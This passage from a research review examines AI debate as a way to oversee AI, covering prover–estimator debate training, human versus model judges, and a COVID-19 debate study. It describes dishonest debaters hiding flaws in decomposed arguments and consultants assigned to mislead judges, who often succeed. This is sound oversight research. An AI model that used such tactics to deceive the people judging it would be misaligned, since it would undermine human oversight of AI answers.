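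The DeepMind result only partly supports the 2024 suggestion that debate had barely helped judges because the debaters were untrained. The answers improved, but the judge's MCC stayed roughly level. Debate's advantage came from the baseline getting worse, which the 2024 comparisons could not have shown because none of their models had trained against the judge.

### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

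Both mathematics experiments used a simple exchange of solution and critique. Theorists have designed more elaborate versions to address a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones and hide the flaw where neither the opponent nor the judge can find it in a reasonable time. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks the subclaim it thinks the estimator has most misjudged and splits it further. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker to settle.

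The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, not locate the hidden flaw, and the prover gains when those probabilities are wrong. The theory guarantees that honest provers gain and dishonest ones lose, as long as small errors about subclaims don't overturn the main claim, a true claim can be broken down into checkable parts, and the estimator responds to the prover as well as it can.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play this game about QuALITY stories. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and both could read the story. Larger models checked the final subclaims by majority vote. The estimator trained on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always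 answers 50% scores 0.25. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Almost nothing improved. Guan and Hou trace the failure to assumptions in the theory:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its Brier score fluctuated without a consistent improvement |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original question |
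| Each player responds well to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its reward stayed negative or near zero |
| The checker is reliable | Its verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to the truth |

In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim has little to do with the one before it, and the estimator's output is close to 50% at every level. Poor subclaims were hard for the checker to assess, so the estimator trained on unreliable labels and gave the prover little useful feedback for improving its subclaims.

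Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not only one of scale, because a game that rewards honesty in theory may not produce it through gradual updates to a model's weights. This concern is reasonable, and the behaviour of DeepMind's critic supports it, but Guan and Hou's own experiment is weak evidence for it. Training ran for up to 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates. A measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so the experiment can't show which strategy the game's incentives would eventually favour.

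Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters. The results were no better, and the larger model took four days for 120 rounds. They kept the debates shallow to save computation and didn't include any cases with deliberately hidden flaws, the problem this form of debate is meant to address. They recommend making the checker reliable first, then training the estimator alone before training the two together. The weak-models defence explains this null result quite well, since the small models often couldn't produce a coherent subclaim and sometimes failed even to state a probability.

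## Human judges compared with model judges

Debate is supposed to help people supervise AI, but the judge in all the training experiments described above was a model. Models are cheap and can give the many thousands of verdicts that training needs. But if they judge debates worse than people do, poor judging may have caused some of the null results, even if the debaters argued well.

This can't explain the early failures, in which the judges were people, but it could explain the flat accuracy Radhakrishnan reported in 2023 and DeepMind's 2024 results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Checking this would require showing the same debates to human and model judges.

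### The same questions for people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human judges with weaker AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and quantum computers. Each question has one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. It had no text to quote from, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

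One question is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for some exploratory research and then lost interest. The debater with the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a sample debate, it objects that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, and its opponent cites Concorde.

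Before the debate, participants said whether they believed such aircraft existed, and the team kept the numbers of people who were right and wrong roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Each person took part only once. The team recruited about 690 people and analysed 507 decisions, though the groups in the results tables add up to 493.

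| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

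The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, so several are as high as 1.0. The test in the third row compares the final score with guessing, because the two questions were different. The discussions made little difference to accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards among people and 57.1% with the models.

The 16-point gain in the second row is probably too high, because that group happened to start well below the others and had more room to improve. The two discussion groups also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone, so their answers can be pooled with that group's. Of the 324 people in all three groups, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Fifty-eight switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger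 than the p-value of 0.028 indicates, but the gain is closer to 10 points than 16.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Among the same 324 people, the change in accuracy was about 13 points better with debate than with consultancy, but by a rough calculation, chance would produce such a gap about one time in ten. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

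People who began with the wrong general belief gained most. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right, while people who began with the right belief went from 62% to 70%. With about 45 people in each half, neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the half that started at 20% also had more room to improve.

Confident verdicts were less reliable in this study than on hidden-text questions. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' study. The verified quotes in that study may explain much of the difference, since judges in this one could not check whether a debater was inventing facts.

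Another weakness is that no subject experts checked the statements used in the questions, which the researchers wrote from sources such as NASA's website. One of the supposedly true general statements, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is debatable.

### Model judges with little room to improve

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight models, all of them weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks. Each judged the questions twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, for a total of just under 200 judgements.

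| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, but the five larger models answered most questions correctly to begin with. Even after losing six points, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 20 points more accurate than people who had read a debate. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points, so a null result from a judge like that is only very weak evidence about whether the debates were any good.

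Claude Sonnet 4's decline is more informative because its initial accuracy was high enough to fall. In debate, it changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected five wrong ones. This judge was too easily persuaded to abandon right answers, and the problem doesn't seem specific to debate, since consultancy lowered its accuracy by about as much (84.4% to 76.6%, p = 0.041).

The small models had a cruder problem in that they favoured whichever debater came first on the page. Llama was right 83% of the time when the debater with the true statement came first, and 42% when that debater came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge that leans so heavily towards the first speaker isn't really weighing the arguments. Swapping the order keeps this from favouring either side in the average, but it doesn't make the judge consider the arguments more carefully.

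To make the larger models start from a similar point to the human participants, the team instructed them to hold a general belief that was true in half the cases. This lowered the accuracy of all five to between 50% and 54% before the debate. With 396 judgements each, GPT-4o then rose from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), about as much as people gained. The other three moved by less than two points. So once the starting points match, the contrast between people and models is much less clear than the paper's title suggests.

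A model can follow an instruction to hold a false belief without being mistaken about anything. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time without the instruction. With it, the model was right 17% of the time before the debate and 6% after. It more likely played the role it was assigned, helped by reading a debater who argued for the same belief, than lost its knowledge that supersonic aircraft exist. The instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so the test partly measures how a model resolves conflicting instructions.

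Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. They also tentatively suggest that it works best when the gap between judge and debater is moderate, but they didn't measure how often the debater knew the answers. The human results fit a slightly different account. Debate is designed for judges who know little about a subject but can tell a better argument from a worse one, and this apparently described the people, who knew less about these subjects than any of the models. The larger models already knew the answers, and the small ones could hardly use the arguments.

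Adding more model judges didn't make up for this. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three, and discussion within the larger panels slightly lowered accuracy. But when the seven judges were a mixture of models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), perhaps because the models made different mistakes.

### People with opinions about COVID-19

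In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people hold stronger views, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they picked 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judges could ask it questions. It also had more information than the judges, because it had reference sources to cite. In the consultancies, it argued for an assigned answer.

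| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4%, 55.9% | 64.2%, 71.1% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 59.3%, 64.3% | 62.0%, 69.0% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges because they were easier for a consultant to mislead. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it 71% of the time and sceptics 53% of the time.

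The sceptics also weren't especially mistaken about these claims, since they started within about four points of the mainstream group. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate corrects false beliefs than the group labels imply. Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy each turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 15% of sessions. Debate did better only because these judges abandoned a right answer less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

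Debate led by only 3.8 points on claims about climate change, but the consultant in that test chose its own side and was right 92.5% of the time.

### Models that imitate people

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the COVID-19 debates. Some of these judges had personas describing a person's demographic profile and views on the disease. Judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas.

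The researchers see this as a promising sign for supervising advanced AI, but it is rather discouraging as evidence that models can stand in for people. A faithful imitation would make the same mistakes as the person and get about the same score. These imitations scored eight points higher, so an experimenter who relied on them would overestimate how well people judge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, models with assigned beliefs came close to human accuracy, so the result seems to depend a good deal on how strongly the prompt suppresses what the model knows.

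Human and model judges with similar totals could also differ in their verdicts. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people as judges of more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human judgements in some respects, but their overall behaviour as judges differed substantially from people's. The judges were assessing the quality of speeches, with no right answers, so the study is evidence about whether models judge like people but not about which judge better.

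### Reading a null result from a model judge

Neither experiment with human judges varied the strength of the debaters. People gained about seven points from GPT-4o and about ten from the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, but the questions, the participants and the rules all differed, so the comparison can't show that the better debater helped more. The results do show that models with no training in debate can already help people on some factual questions.

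The study by Carro and colleagues is more useful for understanding judges, because it kept the debater the same and changed the judges. Accuracy rose by about ten points for people and six for GPT-5.2, and fell by six for Claude Sonnet 4 and 25 for Gemma. A team that tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might well have blamed the debaters or given up on debate. These results support the claim that weak judges caused some of the null results, though judges can be weak in different ways. Gemma followed the order of the speeches, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in too easily, and some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested repeated a critic's claims without checking them.

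Further tests are needed before applying this to DeepMind's 2024 null result. Both studies with human judges used short factual claims, while many of DeepMind's questions were about mathematics and logic. Those questions require a judge to follow a chain of steps, and people without training might do no better at that than the models did.

A null result from a model judge is still a valid result about that judge. If debates help human judges but not model judges, such results understate how useful debate is for people checking an AI system's answers. The results should still concern a developer who plans to train on a model's verdicts, because the model is then the actual judge rather than a substitute for a person.
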